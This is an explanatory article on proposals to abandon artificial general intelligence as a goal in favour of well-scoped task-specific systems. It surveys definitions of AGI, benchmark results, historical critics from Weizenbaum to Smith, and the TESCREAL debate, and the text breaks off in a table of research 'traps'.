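# Calls to abandon AGI as a goal in favor of well-scoped AI systems

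## What general and narrow AI mean, and who wants to stop at narrow

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and several of the largest AI companies aim to build it. Some critics and safety researchers think this goal is a mistake and want developers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

A speech recognizer for Icelandic is a narrow AI system. It turns recordings of spoken Icelandic into text, and if someone asks it a question, it transcribes the question instead of answering it. Its builders train it on recordings with correct transcripts, and they can specify its users, inputs and outputs before they begin. They can also measure its errors, usually with the word error rate, which is the number of words the program got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

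A chat model such as ChatGPT accepts any request a person can type. Users may have it draft a lease, find a bug in a program and explain a blood test, although the company did not list these tasks in advance.

The recognizer is a narrow, or task-specific, system, meaning one built for a single task or a small family of tasks. It is also well-scoped, meaning its makers state the task, users, inputs, outputs and conditions of use in advance so that a tester can check the system against them. Not all narrow systems are well-scoped. A program that ranks job applicants does only one thing, but if its makers never say which jobs and applicants it is for, a tester has little to check it against. The chat service runs on a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, including some its makers did not specify. Such a model need not be AGI, since it may do many tasks poorly. Superintelligence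 is a step beyond AGI and means AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

The word "general" was a criticism of narrow systems from early on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's use and later co-founded DeepMind. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says researchers adopted the term because they saw their field narrowing to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" for everybody else's work, some of which later helped advance machine intelligence. Today's critics of AGI want the field to move back toward the kind of narrow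 work that the term was used to disparage.

### How a model comes to do tasks nobody specified

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or part of one). The model assigns a probability to every candidate. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right word. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

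A model reduces its total prediction error over trillions of words by learning whatever makes text predictable, including skills. The text contains French sentences followed by English translations, exam questions with answers, and bug reports with fixes. A model that can translate, answer questions and fix bugs will predict such text better than one that cannot. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports this argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. On this view, next-word prediction is as specific a task as chess, but it is unusual because it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Because a request is itself text, the user sets the task when using the model, whereas the makers of the Icelandic recognizer had to set it before training.

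In later stages, developers shape the model more deliberately. They train it on sample requests with good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model the company released in September 2026, also mentions targeted training for professional work. So a current model's breadth comes partly from the training text and partly from developers who keep adding tasks.

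### Three definitions of AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work." Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that this definition contains a value judgment, since wages, regulation and institutions determine what counts as economically valuable, and care or ethical judgment may count for little.

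Another approach defines AGI by comparison with human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, from a psychological theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Speech recognition is one of five entries under auditory processing, so even a flawless recognizer would earn only a small part of the total score. Burnell and colleagues, writing at Google DeepMind, also list ten faculties, but they prefer to compare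 a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school and to report a separate result for each faculty.

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person does. This definition emphasizes learning and gives little weight to what a system already knows. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan. About 500 members of the public played the games first, to set a human baseline for the number of actions.

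OpenAI's Astra shows how far these measures diverge. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness (the software around a model) that preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In that kind of setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. With the foundation's standard harness, which carries over only the notes the model saves, it scored 62.7%. Judged by its best result, Astra meets the learning definition as far as this test can measure it.

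Astra probably doesn't meet the cognitive definition of AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, points out that Astra invents a notation for each game and then loses it, so nothing accumulates from task to task. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, a zero for long-term memory storage caps the total score at 90%. Astra's result is an inference, because the scores on their web page cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

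It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI under the charter. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two tests of practical work. The AutomationBench score is more than double the 18.1% of the company's previous model, but these results do not establish that Astra outperforms people at most jobs. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because ARC Prize's games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

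Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found a similar split using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The paper uses the main types of AGI definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance and failed under those based on human cognitive profiles or skill learning. It remained undecided under the economic definition for lack of data on whether AI actually replaces workers. One person did all the scoring, so the exact verdicts deserve some caution. The skill-learning verdict is also already dated, because it relied on a best competition score of 24% on an earlier ARC test.

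### Breadth, ability and autonomy

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for three properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Level of ability is how well it does them. Autonomy is how long and how freely it acts without a person directing each step.

A machine can be general, capable or autonomous without being the other two. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but does nothing else, while the first large language models, as Musser notes, were general but barely articulate. Neither acted on its own. A robot vacuum cleaner works on its own for an hour at a time, but it has only one skill and is not very good at it.

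Breadth is hard to define even on its own. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, among them the variety of tasks, the variety of data, and success on material that was absent from training. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale that separates breadth from ability, with narrow and general systems on one axis and levels from "emerging" to "superhuman" on the other. The scale doesn't specify how many tasks make a system general, so anyone who wants to write the distinction into a rule will have to decide that. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in people or machines, because abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Her argument is a good reason not to imagine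 a single faculty that grows until it can do everything. It has less force against the idea that a system can be broad, since a product that translates, programs and drafts contracts is broad whether or not it relies on a single faculty.

Two further terms, tool AI and agent, differ in autonomy. Tool AI works under people's direction and does not pursue goals on its own. It may be powerful, and some versions are broad. An agent plans and acts over many steps with little human direction. The same model can be either. A chat model that only answers questions is a broad tool, but it becomes an agent when a developer connects it to a computer and lets it click and type for hours. Astra's makers trained it to work as an agent. It can lay out a circuit board in design software or fill out a draft tax return. If it asks the user a question and gets no reply, it goes ahead on sensible assumptions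 unless the decision is consequential.

How much autonomy a system can handle depends on its ability and on how much failure its owner will accept. According to Huxiu, Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but only 70 minutes if the owner wants 80%. The same article describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself but lacked the judgment to do it well. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without much thought, and lost $62,000 in four months.

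As of December 2026, general-purpose models prove major theorems, write most of the leading laboratories' code and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) relays the company's account that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and that Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof had not yet been independently scrutinized. General-purpose models are less dependable in long practical work, as Astra's scores on the two work tests suggest.

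### What the critics ask for

Two camps oppose the AGI goal. AI-ethics critics object mainly to present harms, concentrated power and bad engineering. Safety advocates object mainly because people could lose control of what developers build. Between them they make four demands, which run from a request to researchers up to a prohibition in law:

1. Researchers should drop AGI as their guiding goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, sixteen researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, ask for this and want many specific goals in its place.
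2. Developers should build task-specific systems instead. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue for this in a 2024 paper on the ideology they see behind AGI.
3. Governments should forbid AI that combines great breadth, high ability and high autonomy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, proposes this in a 2025 essay and would keep AI tools.
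4. Governments should ban superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute published a statement to this effect in October 2025, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

Of the writers on this list, only Gebru and Torres ask developers to stop at narrow systems. Aguirre's rule would allow a broad model that people direct. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not forbid anything. They object partly to what they call generality debt, the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A laboratory could answer that objection by stating its purposes while continuing to train large models.

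A laboratory could also stop using the term AGI while still pursuing the same aim. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said in the same interview that people at the company talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in 2026 focus less on AGI than the 2018 charter did. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want a different way of choosing goals, which neither change provides.

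A rule against combining breadth, high ability and autonomy would prohibit more than a ban on superintelligence alone, although the ban sounds more drastic. The ban would still permit an autonomous system that only equals people at everything. The rule would apply earlier in AI development and may already cover a product on sale, because OpenAI sells Astra, which has a good deal of all three. Whether companies would have to withdraw an existing system or only refrain from building one depends on how much ability counts as high.

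## Earlier calls to limit AI, from Weizenbaum to the 1980s

Computer scientists were asking one another not to build certain AI systems two decades before anyone used the term "artificial general intelligence". The best known of them is Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. He took up the question because of a program he had written.

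### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper *ELIZA* described a program that carried on typed conversations in English. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and tried to fit the sentence to a pattern stored with that keyword. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program inserted the text between "you" and "me" into a stock reply to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it replied with an empty remark such as "I see" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

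ELIZA's keywords and patterns were stored in a separate script, so a new script gave the program a new role. With the DOCTOR script, it imitated the kind of psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements back into questions. The program had no representation of what any word meant, and Weizenbaum chose this role because such a therapist can keep a conversation going while appearing to know almost nothing about the world.

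People confided in the program anyway. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, typed a few lines to it and then asked him to leave the room. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *more from point of inflection* (2021), Weizenbaum recalled that some practicing psychiatrists seriously believed DOCTOR could grow into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice in 2023, the company's head of safety reacted similarly, posting about a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with it. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* opens with this episode.

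### From what computers can do to what they ought to do

Weizenbaum answered the psychiatrists by arguing that a computer's intelligence, however great it becomes, stays alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs. A computer does not grow up among people, he argued, so what it learns from experience must differ from what a person learns. He did not argue that computers were too stupid for the job. He had written in the book that he could see "no way to put a bound" on how intelligent a computer might in principle become, and he repeated the line against a critic in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976).

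Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to a short argument. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

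The middle step is a claim about ability that progress could overturn, but Weizenbaum's remarks on machine psychotherapy suggest that the moral conclusion does not depend on it, at least not entirely. When people wanted to judge the machine by its cures, he replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but does too much harm. He feared that patients who took their troubles to a computer would come to see themselves as objects, and that the practice would damage a whole culture's picture of what a human being is. A more skillful program would not remove that worry and might make it worse, since more people would use it.

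In the book, Weizenbaum names two kinds of application to avoid. He called the first kind obscene and thought the mere idea of it should disgust any civilized person. His example was a proposal to couple an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. He also included any system that replaces a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", which covers the automatic therapist. The second kind has irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, and he wanted developers to avoid it unless it met a pressing human need that nothing else could meet. His example of this kind was automatic recognition of human speech, as quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, who accepts that people should argue about the ethics of science but finds these criteria the weaker part of the case.

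Weizenbaum would therefore have objected even to the Icelandic recognizer, a very narrow system. His reasons were partly economic. He expected speech recognition to need such large computers that only governments and a few very big companies, buyers he distrusted, could own one, and he doubted that even a large hospital could afford it for its doctors. The Defense Department was paying for the research, the Navy hoped to command ships by voice, and he thought the department saw the project as a long step toward "a fully automated battlefield". He also expected governments to use speech recognition to listen in on telephone calls. In his reply to McCarthy, he cited 1975 newspaper reports that the National Security Agency was intercepting nearly all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorting it by computer. He inferred that telephone calls escaped only because no machine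 could yet turn speech into text.

The forecast about cost was wrong. Speech recognition runs on a phone, and communities with little money, among them speakers of Māori, have built their own systems. The forecast about surveillance has proved much more accurate, because the same software can transcribe dictated letters and tapped calls for almost nothing. A regulator applying Weizenbaum's second test today would have to weigh both facts, but the test includes no method for doing so.

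### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review called "An Unreasonable Book". He attributed much of its argument to "new left" politics and warned readers about a struggle over academic posts at MIT, but neither charge addresses the argument. McCarthy also read Weizenbaum as saying that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people, and that researchers should give up on a problem they have failed to solve in twenty years. Weizenbaum answered both points by citing pages of the book, which sets no upper bound on machine intelligence and warns against calling something impossible merely because nobody yet knows how to do it.

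Two of McCarthy's points are harder to dismiss. In one, he asked what could be wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum's answer depends on the prediction that patients will come to regard themselves as objects. He offered no evidence for this, though researchers could test it. If patients recovered without coming to see themselves that way, Weizenbaum could still make his claim about culture at large, but that claim is much harder to test and is a weak reason to withhold a treatment that works.

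McCarthy also made a strong point about who would apply the limits. Weizenbaum had written that people with a firm sense of their own identity have no need "to ask what they should do". McCarthy found this menacing because someone would have to interpret it in particular cases, and he expected a self-appointed priesthood to do so. Weizenbaum protested that he meant the reverse, that nobody needs an expert to settle a moral question for them. That may be so, but a limit that each researcher interprets alone gives the public little protection. Buchanan, who thought the book deserved discussion, remarked that knowing someone else has consulted his conscience doesn't necessarily make us feel safer.

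Buchanan took the objection about vagueness further. He argued that the second test would stop almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport, because nearly all of it has side effects that nobody can foresee. He found even the idea of a whole person unclear, because we sometimes want institutions to treat us as anonymous units, as when we vote. He also disliked Weizenbaum's suggestion that refusing to do certain research should need no explanation, since voters and legislators can't make informed decisions about research if scientists won't give reasons. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), rereading the book almost half a century later, still found it sweeping and contradictory.

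Buchanan proposed building programs that can show their line of reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, so that a competent manager can overrule them. He attributed the danger of computers to their versatility and complexity, and some critics now make a similar argument about general-purpose models.

### Predictions that machines would fail

Other critics of the period made claims about ability, and it is possible to check those against what happened.

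The applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which was largely robot building. He approved of automation in principle and thought the bridge worthwhile only so far as it helped the other two. His review was an early call to drop the general project and keep the applications, because he thought the general project was failing. One reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion. If each chess position allows 30 moves, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences, and everyday problems branch much faster.

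McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work consisted of ways to reduce it. He mainly objected that Lighthill's scheme had no place for studying problem-solving in its own right. He also examined Lighthill's best example of conventional engineering beating AI, automatic aircraft landing. McCarthy pointed out that landing systems worked because radio signals gave the plane's exact position relative to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. Landing on a dirt strip with potholes and cows would need AI. Engineers had made the problem easy by controlling the surroundings, which is still how many well-scoped systems succeed.

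Lighthill complained that chess programs had reached only the level of an "experienced amateur", and that programs succeeded only when people put in detailed knowledge of the subject. Both descriptions were fair in 1973, but the limits did not last. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and general-purpose models learn most of what they know from text. McCarthy was not a very good forecaster either. He bet £250 that a program would beat a particular chess master by 1978, and lost. He also thought master-level chess would take more than better search, but the program that won in 1997 relied mainly on enormous amounts of search.

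The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence depends on having a body, being in a situation, and knowing how to do things that nobody can write down as rules. He granted that an artificial agent made of sufficiently humanlike parts might be intelligent, but not a digital computer following rules. He thought such computers could not translate or interpret ordinary sentences in context. He was largely right about the programs of his day. Researchers who tried to write down common sense as rules made slow progress, and the field moved to systems that learn from examples. But his prediction about language was wrong, since those systems translate and interpret ordinary sentences well while running on digital computers without bodies.

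Terry Winograd wrote one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s, which obeyed typed instructions about toy blocks. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, concluded that computers could not understand language. They argued that understanding relies on a shared background that no one can fully spell out, and that speaking means taking on commitments, which a machine cannot do. They wanted designers to build tools that help people keep track of their promises to one another, and Flores's company sold such a tool.

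If their first argument was a forecast of performance, it has failed along with Dreyfus's. Their second argument does not depend on performance. A chatbot's fluency made no difference in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot had told a passenger about a refund. The airline had tried to argue that the chatbot was responsible for itself.

Weizenbaum also made claims of this kind. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) read the book as predicting that machines would never emulate creative imagination. Reviewing a book on expert systems for The New York Review of Books in 1983, Weizenbaum called the ambition of machines that could handle the whole range of human problems "absurd". That word looks badly chosen now that general-purpose models are proving major theorems, but his moral argument did not depend on the claim.

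### The critics of military AI

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for naval commanders. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of conversations among Xerox researchers in California, opposed the plan. Its members Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman argued that AI would be no more reliable than other software in the confusion of war, and that the plan encouraged officers to trust automatic decisions where failure would do the most harm. Weizenbaum held the profession responsible. In a 1986 talk, an edited part of which appears in *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022), he complained that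 his colleagues' casual talk of machines that see, decide and judge helped hide what they were working on.

David Parnas was harder for the Pentagon to dismiss. He was a leading software engineer who had worked for the Navy for years and did not object to weapons work as such. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on the computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned shield against Soviet missiles known as Star Wars. He reasoned that a bridge that holds ten tons will hold five, but software can pass a million tests and fail on the next input, so engineers come to trust a program by using it and repairing it. Nobody could use the shield's software under realistic conditions before a war. Its designers would not know what decoys the enemy had, and a battle lasting minutes would leave no time for repairs. The remaining panelists concluded that the software was feasible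 if the parts of the shield worked with little central coordination. That might have made each part simpler, but there would still have been no way to try the system under realistic conditions before a war.

### Smith on proof and the world

Some computer scientists hoped to make up for the lack of trials by proving mathematically that a program is correct. In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a physicians' congress on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) explained why such a proof would not be enough.

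His opening example is a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up a reflection from the rising moon and indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat did not believe it. The system was new, tensions were not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York.

Smith asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented the alarm. Such a proof requires a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should do, whereas the program sets out how to do it, step by step. The proof shows that anything following the program will satisfy the specification, but this may guarantee little. Suppose the specification requires two numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. A program that always returns *A* = 1 and *B* = *C* satisfies it. Given 14, the program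 returns 1 and 14, although its author wanted 2 and 7. If the author adds that neither number may be 1, a new program can return −1 and −14 and still be provably correct.

More careful drafting would fix that one. Smith's deeper point is that a specification and a program both describe a model, which is a simplified picture of the world. For example, a traffic light that detects cars by their metal works from a model of traffic that leaves out cyclists. A proof compares two descriptions based on the same model, so it cannot reveal what the model leaves out. Smith thought calling this "correctness" was somewhere between misleading and immoral, and proposed the term "relative consistency" instead. The designers at Thule had left the moon out of their model. If they had also left it out of a formal specification, their program could have met that specification and still reported an attack.

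Simulations have the same weakness, because a simulated battle contains only what its designers thought to include. Smith wanted trials in the real setting, with room for failure and people able to step in. Nancy Leveson, who studies software accidents, later came to a similar view from experience. She wrote in a column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

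Parts of Smith's paper are out of date. He said that the missile shield would need at least ten million lines of code, while verification could handle a few hundred. Researchers have since verified much longer programs. He cited a Defense Department task force that wanted a billionfold increase in computing power, roughly what the fastest supercomputers gained between 1985 and 2024. He thought the AI of his time was about as close to human responsibility as mosquitoes are to flying to the moon. None of this affects the gap between model and world, which he expected to cause problems even for a machine as responsible as a person. People reason from partial models too, and he was just as uneasy about giving a person a few seconds to decide on a nuclear strike. He suggested a treaty to slow the weapons down.

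### What survives as machines improve

Lighthill's case against the general project depended on that project continuing to fail, and Dreyfus's depended on computers remaining bad at ordinary language. Anyone who repeats those arguments in 2026 has to explain away systems already in use. Weizenbaum's objection to the automatic therapist becomes stronger as the therapist improves, although it still lacks the evidence needed to answer McCarthy's question. Parnas's argument still applies to any system that cannot be tested realistically before it has to work, however good its programmers, human or machine, are.

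Smith's argument poses problems for both sides of the present dispute. He thought modeling worked best in what Winograd called systematic domains, where the relevant objects and relationships are regular and known beforehand, such as warehouse inventories or flight paths into an airport. That favors narrow systems in orderly settings, and it gives some support to the modern argument that nobody can properly test a system meant for every setting. Yet the Thule radar had one task, which its designers could state exactly. Stating a system's scope in advance gives testers something to check, but designers can still leave out conditions the system will meet, as the radar's designers left out the moon.

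## The argument that AGI is an ideological goal

Weizenbaum and Parnas objected to particular machines. Timnit Gebru, who works on algorithmic bias, and Émile P. Torres, who spent years in one of the movements they now criticize, ask why anyone wants to build a general one. Gebru and Torres published their answer, *The TESCREAL bundle*, in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. The argument has four steps:

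1. AGI has no agreed specification.
2. Organizations in the field still treat building it as an aim that needs no defense.
3. A family of beliefs about transcending humanity explains this aim, and engineering need does not.
4. Researchers should therefore work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

Critics compare definitions of AGI to show that it lacks a specification. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* includes four. The OpenAI charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI in 2007, wanted a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, asked only for the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated human, so a program could meet his definition without meeting theirs. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig,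 who wrote the standard AI textbook, describe a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment.

In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres ask why the field so often presents AGI as an "unquestioned goal". They attribute this to seven related beliefs and movements, abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, adherents hope that technology will carry humanity beyond its biological limits and into space, and they expect superhuman AI to determine whether that happens. They also want to use careful calculation, often on behalf of vast numbers of future people, to choose what we should work on now.

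Gebru and Torres trace this family of ideologies to eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement's products harm marginalized groups as a result.

### How much the beliefs explain

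Most of the evidence for this argument concerns who promoted AGI and who funded it. Goertzel wanted what he called "transhuman AGI". In a 2023 conversation with Torres, published in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says that reading Goertzel convinced her that the link between AGI and eugenics was direct. Globaia reports that DeepMind's founders secured money from the investor Peter Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI. It also reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million, and that Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist.

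This is good evidence about how the companies began, but it explains less about why they continue. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reached a reported $10 billion in 2023, more than 300 times the Open Philanthropy grant, and Microsoft can want a return on that money without holding any theory of the far future. Torres accepted part of this in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, writing that the profit motive is only part of the picture and that the beliefs are an equally integral part.

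Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, concede that not everyone pursuing AGI subscribes to these ideologies but hold that the ideologies still drive the race. That limits the claim to the people who set the goals and pay for the work. Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that neural-network researchers such as Hinton and Bengio had not belonged to the bundle, and that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI brought those researchers together with its adherents.

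The goal of building AGI is also older than most of the ideologies said to motivate it. The 1955 proposal that launched AI as a field already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought. Gebru sees eugenic undertones there too, but they are a looser connection than a grant. Differing definitions of AGI also weaken the argument, because the more they differ, the less likely it is that one set of beliefs explains why people want all of those machines.

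### From the origin of a goal to its merit

Even if the history is right in every detail, it does not show that AGI is a bad goal. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation and regression into statistics. Nobody concludes from this that researchers should stop fitting regressions, which are common in the kind of narrow system that Gebru and Torres recommend.

The history of AGI can remove a presumption in its favor. A student who backs AGI because the whole field seems to regard it as the natural next step should be less confident on learning that a few funders with unusual beliefs helped make it look natural. The student then needs another reason to support the goal. Gebru and Torres also need more than this history to show that the goal is wrong, and they offer reasons concerning testing, cost and accountability.

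The case for abandoning AGI as a goal has to depend mainly on the argument about testing. If engineers cannot design proper safety tests for a system with no defined job, that is true regardless of who builds the system or what they believe, and it directly supports the advice to work on defined tasks.

The energy, labor and data that go into general models support the case for narrow systems only indirectly. They are a reason to prefer smaller systems, and narrow systems are usually smaller, but a general model that replaced thousands of narrow ones might use less of all three than they did. A better example in the paper is Lesan, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer reported that investors backed out because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models performed poorly in those languages.

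Gebru and Torres argue that describing software as a thinking being draws attention away from the company that sells it, and that describing AGI work as "safety" lets a company pose as humanity's guardian while it releases unsafe products. But companies can also evade responsibility for narrow systems. Gebru's own examples of present harm in the Truthdig conversation include single-task systems, such as face recognition that led to false accusations of crime and detectors of machine-written text that led to false accusations of cheating. The detectors, including one that OpenAI quietly withdrew, show one advantage of a defined task, because anyone with essays of known authorship could measure how often they were wrong.

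Without the testing argument, the conclusion that developers should abandon AGI as a goal doesn't follow. Heavy energy use might justify limits, and evasion might justify stricter liability, but a developer could comply with both and keep building general models.

### Brennan's reply

Ozy Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and focuses on the ideology. Brennan grants that the label is useful for showing outsiders what certain people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone and wants AI research stopped, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would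 be obvious to a medieval peasant.

Brennan objects that Torres assumes everyone in a conversation believes its premises. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI but reject transhumanism, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Torres's evidence that the ideology is dangerous is mostly philosophers' thought experiments, such as whether to torture one person to spare an unimaginable number of others a speck of dust in the eye, and Brennan finds little sign that anyone acts on them.

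The example of Yudkowsky and Andreessen is a bigger problem for Gebru and Torres than Brennan suggests. If the same premises lead Yudkowsky to demand a halt and Andreessen to demand faster development, the premises alone cannot explain why companies build AGI. Gebru and Torres reply that utopia and apocalypse are two sides of the same coin. Gebru says that fear of what Google might do with DeepMind led Elon Musk and others to found OpenAI, and that people who distrusted OpenAI left to found Anthropic. This plausibly explains how fear became a reason to build AGI, but it doesn't account for people whose fear leads them to campaign against building it.

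Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it, whatever value they place on people not yet born. This seems right when the estimated danger is large and near. When it is tiny, whether to worry depends on how much one values future people, but Brennan maintains that hardly anyone worried about AI reasons from tiny odds. Gebru recalls someone trying to persuade her with that argument more than ten years before the Truthdig conversation. So the argument did circulate, though we can't tell from one recollection how common it was.

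In the weaker final part of the essay, Brennan traces the critique to Torres's wider hostility to technological progress, citing calls to slow or halt innovation. Brennan thus makes the same mistake that critics find in the TESCREAL argument, judging a position by its author's other beliefs. Gebru builds AI systems herself, and the paper calls for more of them, built for defined tasks. Brennan acknowledges that the essay is mostly about Torres, and does not address the testing argument.

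*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper critical of AGI and led by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, also warns that AGI skeptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating the people they criticize as more alike than they are.

### The case without the genealogy

In a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether AGI helps researchers choose worthwhile goals. Their argument does not depend on anyone's ideology. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

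| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about goals | News stories repeat claims about AGI as if everyone meant the same thing by it |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to refute | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to their visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | A definition passes off a political or ethical choice as a technical one | Proposals to measure "universal intelligence" do not examine which abilities are worth wanting |
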